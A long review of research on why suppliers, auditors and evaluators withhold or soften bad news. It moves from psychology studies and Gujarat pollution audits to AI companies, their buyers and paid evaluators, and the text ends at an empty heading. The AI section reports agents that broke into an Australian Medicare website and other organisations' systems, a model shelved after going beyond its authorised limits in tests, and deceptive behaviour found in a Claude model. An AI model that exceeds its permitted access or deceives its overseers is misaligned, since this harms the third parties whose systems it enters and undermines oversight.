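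*A Self-Presentational Approach to Transmission of Good and Bad News* reports two studies of whether depending on someone affects which news people pass on to them. In the first, 275 university students said how likely they would be to pass on a piece of news. The researchers varied whether the news was good or bad and how much the student depended on the recipient. Students who depended more on the recipient were more likely to pass on good news and less likely to pass on bad news. A wish to win the recipient's favour accounted for much of the pattern. In the second study, with 74 participants, people again preferred to pass on good news, but dependence made no clear difference. A study of that size could easily miss a modest effect, so the second result weakens the first without refuting it. The first study is also limited because the students only said what they would do in an imagined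 situation.

Researchers disagree about why people keep quiet. If messengers mainly fear looking bad, they should be most careful with a recipient who has power over them, but power should matter less if they mainly dislike upsetting people. In *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013), researchers timed how long one woman in each of 165 pairs took to give the other good or bad news. The mum effect was about as strong between friends as between strangers, and the data were more consistent with a fear of looking bad than with a dislike of upsetting people. *It's More Than Self-Presentation* reports an experiment in which 309 people gave news face to face, by text message or by email. They were as reluctant to give bad news by email as in person, which the researchers thought was more consistent with a private fear of distressing the recipient.

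Unlike these messengers, a contractor's engineer has to report faults as part of the job. Head and colleagues had 35 students play middle managers who were told to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The managers delivered bad news face to face more often than in any other way, though the researchers had expected them to use memos. When they had to refuse a pay rise, they chose a meeting twice as often as all other methods combined. A clear duty to deliver news may therefore change how people handle it. But the study could not test whether people would withhold bad news, because the managers were instructed to pass everything on. They were also telling people below them, whereas a contractor reports to someone with power over its income.

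People whose job is to judge others often soften what they report. *Assessor discomfort and failure to fail in clinical performance assessments* describes a small survey of people who assess trainees. Twenty-three of them had given a trainee some negative assessment in the previous year, and most of the 23 answered questions about how they had done it.

| What the assessor did | Share who agreed |
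|---|---|
| Emphasised positive things to make the trainee feel better | 18 of 22 |
| Did not point out all of the weaknesses | 5 of 23 |
| Tried to make the assessment sound nicer than it was | 4 of 21 |
| Left out some of the negative information | 4 of 23 |

Most of these assessors softened the news, and about a fifth admitted withholding part of it. The true share may be higher, since assessors may not like to admit withholding news and the questions covered only those who had given some bad news. The trainees did not employ or pay the assessors, so the softening probably had little to do with money.

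### Software suppliers

A software client often can't tell how much of a program works until late in a project, so it relies heavily on what the supplier reports. In the CONFIRM project, which failed at a cost of $125 million, managers deliberately covered up major technical and performance problems, and the auditors who discovered the cover-up did not speak out.

Researchers have usually attributed silence about problems in software projects to fear of punishment, including losing a job. When a company hires programmers in another country, loyalty within the supplier's team and the lack of an easy way to raise concerns may also keep people quiet. In *Mum Effect as an Offshore Outsourcing Risk*, Sajeev and Ramingwong studied this in Thailand by comparing IT professionals with students. Both groups shared a culture but only the professionals had work experience, so a difference between them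 would suggest that the workplace had an effect. However, the study examined how people perceived the risk, which may differ from how they act when a real project is failing.

*Mitigating vendor silence in offshore outsourcing* (Jain, Simon and Poston, 2011) develops a framework for how client managers can get a supplier's employees to report problems promptly and offer ideas. It gives a large role to how well the two sides adapt to each other's culture. The framework is useful for managing a supplier, but it does not measure how much more a supplier would report if it depended less on the client. To measure that, a researcher has to know both the truth and what the supplier reported, and be able to change the supplier's incentives.

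### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report an experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in its waste water and air emissions, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

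Under the usual system, the plant chose the auditor and paid for the audit. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could take away a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

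The low prices of audits also suggest that many auditors made up at least some of their readings. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or roughly $480, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Some plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. An auditor who took all the samples would lose money at these prices.

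The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the usual one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
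3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about the checks but not which plants the checkers would visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the checkers also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system. Auditors there didn't know about these visits in advance, and the results didn't affect their pay.

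### How far false passes fell

The auditors the plants had chosen reported far too many readings just inside the legal limit. For particles from boilers, they reported 73 percent of readings as between 75 and 100 percent of the limit and 7 percent as above it. When the checkers measured the same thing, they found 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit.

The next table covers all the pollutants. Its figures come from adding up the researchers' estimates, so they are approximate.

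| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to checkers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

Duflo and colleagues treat the gap as the share of readings that auditors falsely passed. By that measure, the reform removed about four-fifths of false passes. Roughly three in ten plants in the trial filed no report in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for this, their estimate of the fall in false passes went from 23 to 19 percentage points.

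Some reports were still dishonest after the reform. For the same airborne particles, auditors in the reformed system put 39 percent of readings just inside the limit, compared with 14 percent of the checkers' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at a plant in the reformed system than at one that had hired them directly. The difference therefore did not arise simply because more honest firms signed up for the reform, or because firms didn't know how to report bad readings.

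### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was lower at the reformed plants by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings usually vary. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

A few very dirty plants in the usual system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe the high readings were real. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants cut pollution the most but often remained above the limit.

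The regulator's penalties explain why. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit. Plants with moderate violations had little to fear from an honest report. The researchers tentatively estimated the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefits at $7,300, but warned that these figures rest on strong assumptions.

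### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of who pays. With random assignment and payment from a central fund, an auditor could no longer lose a client by reporting bad news. The repeat checks made it riskier to stay silent, and the accuracy pay rewarded telling the truth. Any of these changes could have reduced the false passes.

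Auditors in the reformed system reported more pollution from the start of the first year, before their pay depended on accuracy. Their reported readings jumped by another 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, although the researchers did not randomise when it started, so something else could have changed at the same time.

Higher pay alone probably did little. The researchers estimated that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would have to spend 26,000 rupees more per plant to do the work properly, while average pay rose by only 21,000. The difference between the best and worst rates in the second year, 17,500 rupees, would not have covered that cost either. So an auditor could still have made more money from some plants by inventing readings. Those who did the work may have done it because they feared losing their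 certificates or their place in the scheme.

Tentative evidence also suggests that checks help even when the plant still picks and pays the auditor. Near the end of the trial, audit firms that had recently had a client checked began to report more accurately at plants under the usual system. They seem to have realised that those plants could get a surprise visit too.

The parts of the reform also support one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite occasional checks. If nobody checked the audits, an assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a side payment from the plant. Duflo and colleagues note that the results might fade over a longer period, for instance if the checkers began to collude with the auditors.

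### Standard and Poor's changes who pays

Changes in who pays credit-rating agencies make it easier to isolate the payer's effect. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) used to charge the investors who read its ratings, but in July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

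*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P began charging issuers. Because the bonds were the same, changes in the companies or the economy would affect both ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, S&P's ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

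According to Jiang and colleagues, S&P's ratings rose by about 20 percent of a rating category on average, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up a category and left the rest alone. The higher ratings cut the bonds' interest rates by about a tenth of a percentage point, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only for bonds where S&P had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring a high fee, or where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating.

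This pattern is hard to explain by general optimism at S&P. But higher ratings aren't always less accurate. A company that pays a rating agency may also show it more private information, some of which will be favourable. Evidence supports this explanation too. More optimistic ratings from agencies that charged issuers predicted higher profits, and those agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after the change. The switch is therefore stronger evidence that ratings rose when issuers paid than that the ratings became dishonest.

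More recent comparisons also suggest that the amount of business at stake matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency that charged issuers and one that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the agency that charged issuers probably had more business to lose. This is close to the idea of supplier dependence, since both that agency's ratings and the payments it risked losing varied between customers.

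### Deliberate and unconscious shading

The Gujarat auditors who reported readings they had never taken must have known what they were doing. Honest wishful thinking would not explain why 73 percent of the particle readings were just below the limit, either. But people can give biased reports that they believe. An engineer who hopes a part is safe may accept a reassuring test at once and repeat a worrying one until the result looks better. The recorded results then favour the part, even though the engineer did not intend to deceive anyone.

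Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that this is the main danger in accounting. In Duflo and colleagues' summary, auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial once they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. The Gujarat trial is consistent with this argument, because reading an instrument leaves much less room for self-deception than judging whether a company's accounts are fair. The trial does show that better incentives can remove most deliberate misreporting.

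The two kinds of shading call for different remedies. Penalties for lying can deter an auditor who knows that a report is false, but they do little to deter one who believes it. The *Boyle* defence, which rewards military contractors for disclosing known dangers, has the same limit, because managers who have convinced themselves that a danger is not real may think they have nothing to report.

An agency that suspects unconscious bias could give the same data to a second team that has no stake in the answer. It could also require engineers to write down before a test which result would make them stop. Paying for accuracy might help with both conscious and unconscious bias, since it gives a person who trusts a comfortable answer a reason to check it again. But it works only where someone later learns the right answer.

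Investigators can sometimes tell from a company's internal records whether it misled others deliberately or believed what it said. Boeing's minutes about how to describe MCAS are good evidence of a deliberate choice. McDonnell Douglas's reassurance about the A-12 was deliberately misleading if the executive who gave it had seen the company's estimate. Thiokol's managers are harder to judge, since they may have believed their conclusion by the time they called Marshall back.

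In 2011, Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency's surveillance team had judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented team. The difference between the two teams' judgements also predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had better information than it used in its ratings. The comparison doesn't show whether the business-oriented team ignored that information on purpose or honestly preferred its own more favourable assumptions.

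### How far the results apply to contractors

In both Gujarat and the bond market, the people who paid for the reports were not the people who needed them to be true. A polluting plant wanted a passing report to show the regulator, and a bond issuer wanted a high rating to show investors. NASA, by contrast, both paid Thiokol and relied on its warnings, and it could lose a crew if a warning was missing. Such a customer should be less willing than a polluting plant to pay for false reassurance. The auditor studies therefore apply less well to Thiokol than to Boeing's certifiers, who reported to the FAA on the company that paid them, or to the outside evaluators whom AI companies hire.

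The difference is smaller when a customer is divided, as the Pentagon was over the A-12. When it dealt with the contractors, the Navy's programme office was in some ways like a plant that prefers a passing report.

Auditors also differ from contractors in that they sell the report itself, which describes somebody else's plant. A contractor sells hardware or a service, and its warning is often an admission about its own work. It may face a repair bill, blame and a weaker position in the next competition at once, so it could be more reluctant than an auditor to report bad news. But people can rarely link a particular death to a false pollution reading, while investigators of a rocket explosion can go straight to the rocket's maker, and engineers who picture the crew may refuse to keep quiet whatever the consequences. Students who pass on news of a phone call don't face anything like this, so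 the percentages from those experiments can't predict how often an engineer will stay silent.

The remedies also suit some contractors better than others. Gujarat had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, but NASA could not have assigned its booster contract at random, because only Thiokol could build the motors. Checkers in Gujarat could also remeasure a plant's waste water within days. Nobody could have rechecked Thiokol's warning about cold O-rings that way before the launch, or paid its engineers according to how accurate the warning proved to be.

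A customer could still use parts of the Gujarat scheme for the work around the hardware. It could pay independent engineers from its own budget, assign them at random to review contractors' hazard analyses, and have a second group repeat a fifth of the reviews. If it began with half of its programmes, it could test whether these engineers reported more faults than reviewers the contractors chose. Accidents are too rare to serve as the measure, so the customer would have to compare how many confirmed faults each set of reviewers found and how early they reported them.

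## AI companies and their buyers: contracts, incidents and paid evaluators

A company that sells access to an AI model knows things about it that buyers don't, such as how it behaved in safety tests and internal runs. Thiokol and Boeing also knew things about their products that their customers didn't. But Thiokol sold its shuttle motors to one agency, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, sell to thousands of companies and millions of people. The outside evaluators who test these companies' models have far fewer clients, so their dependence on each client is closer to Thiokol's.

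### How AI companies earn their money

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), about $3.8 billion of the company's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025 came from customers who paid for Claude by usage. Subscriptions brought in $789 million.

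A customer that pays by use can cut its spending as soon as it hears about a fault, without waiting for a renewal decision or an award-fee board. Anthropic warned investors that many of its biggest customers have no long-term contracts and could reduce or stop their spending. A subscriber pays the same fee however much it uses the model, so the AI company keeps that income at least until the subscription ends.

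Government contracts are a third source of income. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

Payment by use gives an AI company a reason to keep a faulty model running. If the company switches the model off for repairs, customers stop paying at once, and the company normally pays for the repair itself, as a contractor does under a fixed-price contract. Payment by use also lacks the reward for early warnings that is needed in Levitt and Snyder's economic model.

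### How much one buyer can take away

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) gives the company's later figures. The table combines them with those for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.59 billion | $16.29 billion (January to June) |
| Largest customers | Two with 12% of revenue each | None above 10% (January to September) |
| Five largest customers together | Not given | About 25% (January to September) |
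| Sold through cloud companies | 47% | 48% (January to June) |
| Customers worth at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months | More than 950 (September) | More than 11,900 (September) |

Anthropic's five largest customers in 2026 brought in an average of about 5 percent of its revenue each. Losing one would hurt, but Anthropic could survive it much more easily than Thiokol's motor business could have survived losing NASA.

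Having many buyers protects a company less when they all use the same product. In an invented example, a contractor has one customer worth $100 million in future profit, and an AI company has 100 customers worth $1 million each. Reporting a fault lowers each customer's chance of staying by 20 percentage points, and a failure would cost either company $200 million. If the fault affects only one of the AI company's customers, reporting it costs $200,000 on average, so the company should report it whenever the chance of failure is above 0.1 percent. If the fault is in the model that all 100 use, reporting it to all of them costs $20 million on average, and the threshold rises to 10 percent, the same as for the contractor.

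One buyer can therefore put less pressure on an AI company than NASA could put on Thiokol, but the company may be just as afraid of how the whole market will react.

Anthropic also depends heavily on the cloud companies that resell Claude. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of its sales in 2025, up from 11 percent in 2023. Both have invested in Anthropic, supply its computing power and sell competing models. Anthropic contracts directly with the buyers it reaches through them, unlike a subcontractor that deals with the final customer through a prime contractor. But Amazon and Google collect many of the bills and can decide how hard to promote Claude, so Anthropic probably has more to fear from either of them than from most of its ordinary customers.

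### How easily buyers can leave

Some buyers would find it hard to leave their AI supplier quickly. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) cites a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, which sells automation software. By the executives' estimates, 47 percent of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Most of the executives had probably not experienced such a shutoff.

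Many buyers got some experience of losing access to a supplier's models in the summer of 2026, when the government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models. Jan Karstens, a technology executive, told ITPro that Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He said teams that had prepared to lose a supplier barely noticed, while the others had to scramble.

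Buyers also seem to move their spending when another company's model improves. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third. He considered this slow for the company, blamed it mainly on models that users liked less than OpenAI's, and expected a newer Claude model to restore faster growth. Others have suggested a seasonal dip, so the figures don't prove that customers switched. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) also described companies' growing worry about the price of AI as a threat to Anthropic's revenue.

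An AI company may also value a customer for what it will spend later. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), for every $100 that customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same customers were spending about $900 by September 2026, including those who had cut back or left. While spending grows this fast, losing a customer costs the company much more than that customer's current bill. Anthropic also needs the growth to pay for the computing deals it has signed for the next ten years, which could cost as much as $807 billion, although some are conditional.

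The seller can also end the relationship. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying Cursor, a programming tool that offers several companies' models, and proposed to end access on 12 November. SpaceX, which sells the rival model Grok, had just bought Cursor. The case shows that the buyer may be the more dependent side, although the decision had nothing to do with bad news. A buyer in that position has less power to make its supplier admit a fault or to punish it for doing so.

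### Who finds a fault and who bears the harm

Buyers can notice when a model writes code that doesn't work, but they can't see what it did during training or in the company's own tests. NASA's engineers had studied Thiokol's damaged O-rings for years and could argue about what the damage meant, whereas an AI company's customer usually doesn't know which tests the company ran. If the company reports nothing, the customer can't tell whether it had a clean result, a bad result or no result. In Dye's model, this uncertainty lets a seller hide its worst news.

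An AI company may itself be unaware of flaws in its models. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its ability to measure how well its models follow its intentions "may decline as a result" of the models getting better at concealing their behaviour. Anthropic also warns in the filing that flawed models could undermine its safety research, because its models now do a growing share of that research.

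An AI company's models may harm people who aren't its customers. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic told investors that its models might access other people's systems against a user's intention, and that it could be sued over harm its models cause. Nolan reports a further warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. An AI company that can't pay for all the harm has too little financial reason to report a danger, like the small supplier in the reporting rule.

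Competition makes the effect of an incident harder to predict. A company that reports one may lose customers to rivals that have said nothing about the same fault in their own models, but it loses fewer if customers blame the whole industry. Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could damage the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

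### What refusing the Pentagon cost Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon, one of Anthropic's most powerful customers, demanded the right to use any AI it bought for every lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the following dates from a court opinion. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on 26 February. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk. On 6 March, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

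This dispute was over how the customer could use the product, not a newly discovered fault, but Anthropic's position included a safety warning. According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, the company argued that current models are not reliable enough to make lethal decisions by themselves. Like Thiokol on the evening before Challenger's launch, Anthropic told a government customer not to use its product under certain conditions. Both customers objected, but unlike Thiokol, which gave way the same night, Anthropic kept its position.

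The Pentagon contract was worth at most about 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. But Hegseth's measures also required military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with the company, and Anthropic said the designation could cost it billions of dollars. A large customer that can drive away a supplier's other customers can therefore have power over the supplier well beyond the value of its own contract.

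Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked some of the measures in March while the case continued, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims. She found that the company's public criticism had been a substantial motive for the punishment. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, the Pentagon had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". So the law may protect a supplier from retaliation for speaking out without protecting it from losing the contract.

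On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but said the matter turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the two courts did not disagree about the company's motives. The law in the California case required a bad motive, but the majority in Washington read its own law as requiring only a reasonable concern about risk. As evidence of risk, the majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break the company's terms.

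The law loosely called "the California law" is a federal statute, and both laws apply nationwide. The appeals court's reasoning matters for other suppliers because an AI company that tells the Pentagon its model will refuse certain tasks may give the Pentagon a lawful reason to exclude it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the ruling exposes contractors who rely on Claude to legal risk and disruption.

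The ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broad legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

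Anthropic kept growing despite the dispute, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier. It might have grown faster without the dispute, and Lin's order in March limited the damage. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could still lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts.

The case fits the idea that a supplier with many other customers can risk refusing one customer's demands, but one case can't establish it. Anthropic had other reasons to refuse. It is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people its conduct affects. Giving in might also have damaged its reputation with customers and staff who value its limits on military use.

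### What OpenAI told Australia, and when

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, broke into a website run by the Australian government. The site publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance programme. Documents released to Australia's parliament in November give an unusually detailed record of how the news travelled, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates:

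| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, researching medical spending, gains access to non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the website |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the website offline |
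| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |

OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency, including at least 29 after its own security team had recorded the incident. The search through old runs may explain why OpenAI didn't find the breach until August, but not why it then took another four weeks to tell the agency.

OpenAI withheld the news at first, then emailed it to an inbox meant for security tips from the public. The email concerned a "security vulnerability", which makes it sound like a tip about someone else's weak website, although OpenAI's own agent had broken in. OpenAI perhaps softened the news this way, but the email did say that an OpenAI model had gained access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

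Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Neither Albanese's remarks nor Information Age's account of the emails identifies the Australian government as a customer in this matter. The agent, which OpenAI was running internally for its own purposes, broke into a website owned by Services Australia. The delay is therefore not evidence that OpenAI feared losing a contract. The company may have been checking its findings, taking legal advice, dealing with other incidents first or avoiding embarrassment, but the emails don't show which.

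The agency was in no hurry to publish the news either. On 18 September, a member of a minister's staff asked whether OpenAI would announce the breach, since the company had said it would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days. The agency's head of information security replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree to announce nothing without mutual consent. He may have wanted time to secure the website. But an organisation harmed by a company can press it to delay disclosure, even when the company wants to be open about the incident.

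### What the companies disclosed and held back from release

Other incidents that summer came to light faster. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced on 16 July that it had been attacked. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, and it published a technical report on 26 August. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

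Both companies disclosed information that could hurt their sales. However, Hugging Face had already made its attack public, so OpenAI could not have kept that incident secret. Hugging Face's disclosure also gave other companies good reason to search their own records before someone else found a similar case. Anthropic's disclosure came two weeks later. The timing fits the reporting rule, which predicts that a company will disclose more when it expects others to discover the truth.

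OpenAI also gave up income over a safety concern. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving the model is stronger evidence of caution than a press statement, because customers could not buy it. But by then OpenAI's earlier incidents had drawn attention from governments, and holding back a product is different from telling buyers about a fault in one they already use.

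In its filing, Anthropic revealed that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Companies selling shares have to describe their risks to investors, and they usually list many. Readers disagreed about how frank Anthropic had been. Nolan called its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company preparing to go public, while thezvi thought it had played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. The filing was addressed to investors, and a business that uses Claude would have to read its 335 pages to find the warnings that might affect it.

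### Evaluators who depend on the laboratories

AI companies ask outside organisations to test their models and often cite the results when they release a model. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length and difficulty of the tasks a model can complete by itself. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their users. Irregular, a commercial security company, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks.

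An AI laboratory decides which evaluators get early access to a model, how long they have and how much they can see. An evaluator that loses this access can't easily find the same work elsewhere, because only a few companies build the most advanced models. If an evaluator divided its work equally among four laboratories, each would control a quarter of it. By comparison, Anthropic's five largest customers each bring in about 5 percent of its revenue.

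Refusing payment removes only part of an evaluator's dependence on the company it evaluates. METR said in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had accepted no money for the evaluation. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR said this condition had not applied to its other published reports. Irregular sells its services to laboratories, so it can lose both income and access.

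Unlike a polluting plant in Gujarat, an AI laboratory has its own reasons to want the truth, since it needs to know whether a model is dangerous before releasing it. But it may also want a favourable result to show the public, so an evaluator might be blunt in private and much gentler in the published version. The evaluator's right to publish is therefore at least as important as who pays for the evaluation.

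Evaluators can give laboratories very unwelcome advice, as Apollo did in 2025 after testing an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Apollo found so much deceptive behaviour that it advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. Anthropic printed this advice in its own report on the model. By then it was releasing a later version that it considered improved, so publishing the criticism harmed the company less than publishing an objection to the final model would have.

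METR likewise published an unfavourable report on how OpenAI's agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack, but the public already knew about the attack. Neither case shows what an evaluator would do if it were the only outsider that knew of a danger and the laboratory wanted to keep it private.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Thezvi writes that Anthropic keeps this promise in its filing but makes other steps to slow AI development depend on the rest of the industry.

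An evaluator inside the company could see which tests its staff had run, so the company could no longer easily pretend to have no result, which is the problem in Dye's model. But this helps outsiders only if the evaluator is allowed to tell them. Boeing's certifiers also worked inside the company, and some did not tell the FAA what they knew about MCAS. Embedded evaluators could face the same difficulty if a laboratory can choose them, end their placement or stop them from publishing.

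Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. Compulsory audits would stop a laboratory from avoiding a bad report by not hiring an auditor, but they would not be enough to make the auditor independent. Gujarat's pollution audits were also compulsory, and many were still false. The effect of the Illinois audits will depend on who chooses, pays and checks the auditors.

### Whom the law requires companies to tell

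New laws require AI companies to report some incidents, mostly to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models and for AI systems used in high-risk areas such as hiring.

| Law | Who must receive the report | Time limit | Must the company tell buyers? |
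|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | No |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Not under the incident rule |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | Usually 15 days, less for the gravest incidents | Yes, in some cases |

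The last row contains the clearest duty to a buyer. A company that finds its high-risk system breaks the Act's requirements must correct it and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using it. However, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also requires makers of general-purpose models to document the models' abilities and limits for businesses that build on them, but this duty does not extend to warning those businesses of each incident.

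These laws make silence riskier because a regulator may later ask why a company did not report. They work like the liability in the reporting rule, and they also specify exactly when the time limit starts. But each law covers only certain events. California's definition mainly covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make such harm more likely. The breach of the Medicare website, in which OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, probably would not qualify.

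California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a company can report an incident without its customers finding out. This may encourage companies to report frankly, since a confidential report is less likely to reduce their sales. But buyers can't act on a report they don't see, so a regulator has to act on it.

SB 53 protects an AI company's employees who are responsible for assessing serious risks when they report those risks to the authorities. It does not protect the staff of an outside evaluator. By contrast, the federal law on defence contractors also covers subcontractors' employees.

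A buyer that wants to hear about faults directly will usually have to put this in its contract. The contract could require the AI company to report certain test results, disclose incidents within a fixed number of days, and let the buyer leave without penalty if the news is bad. Charles Radclyffe, a software executive quoted by ITPro, advises buyers to ask at least how much notice they will get before major changes to a model. A customer that spends tens of millions of dollars a year may be able to insist on such terms. According to the data firm Sacra, Anthropic also has about 40 million smaller customers, who together provide roughly a quarter of its revenue, and few of them can negotiate.

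## Tests of whether AI products soften bad news for their users

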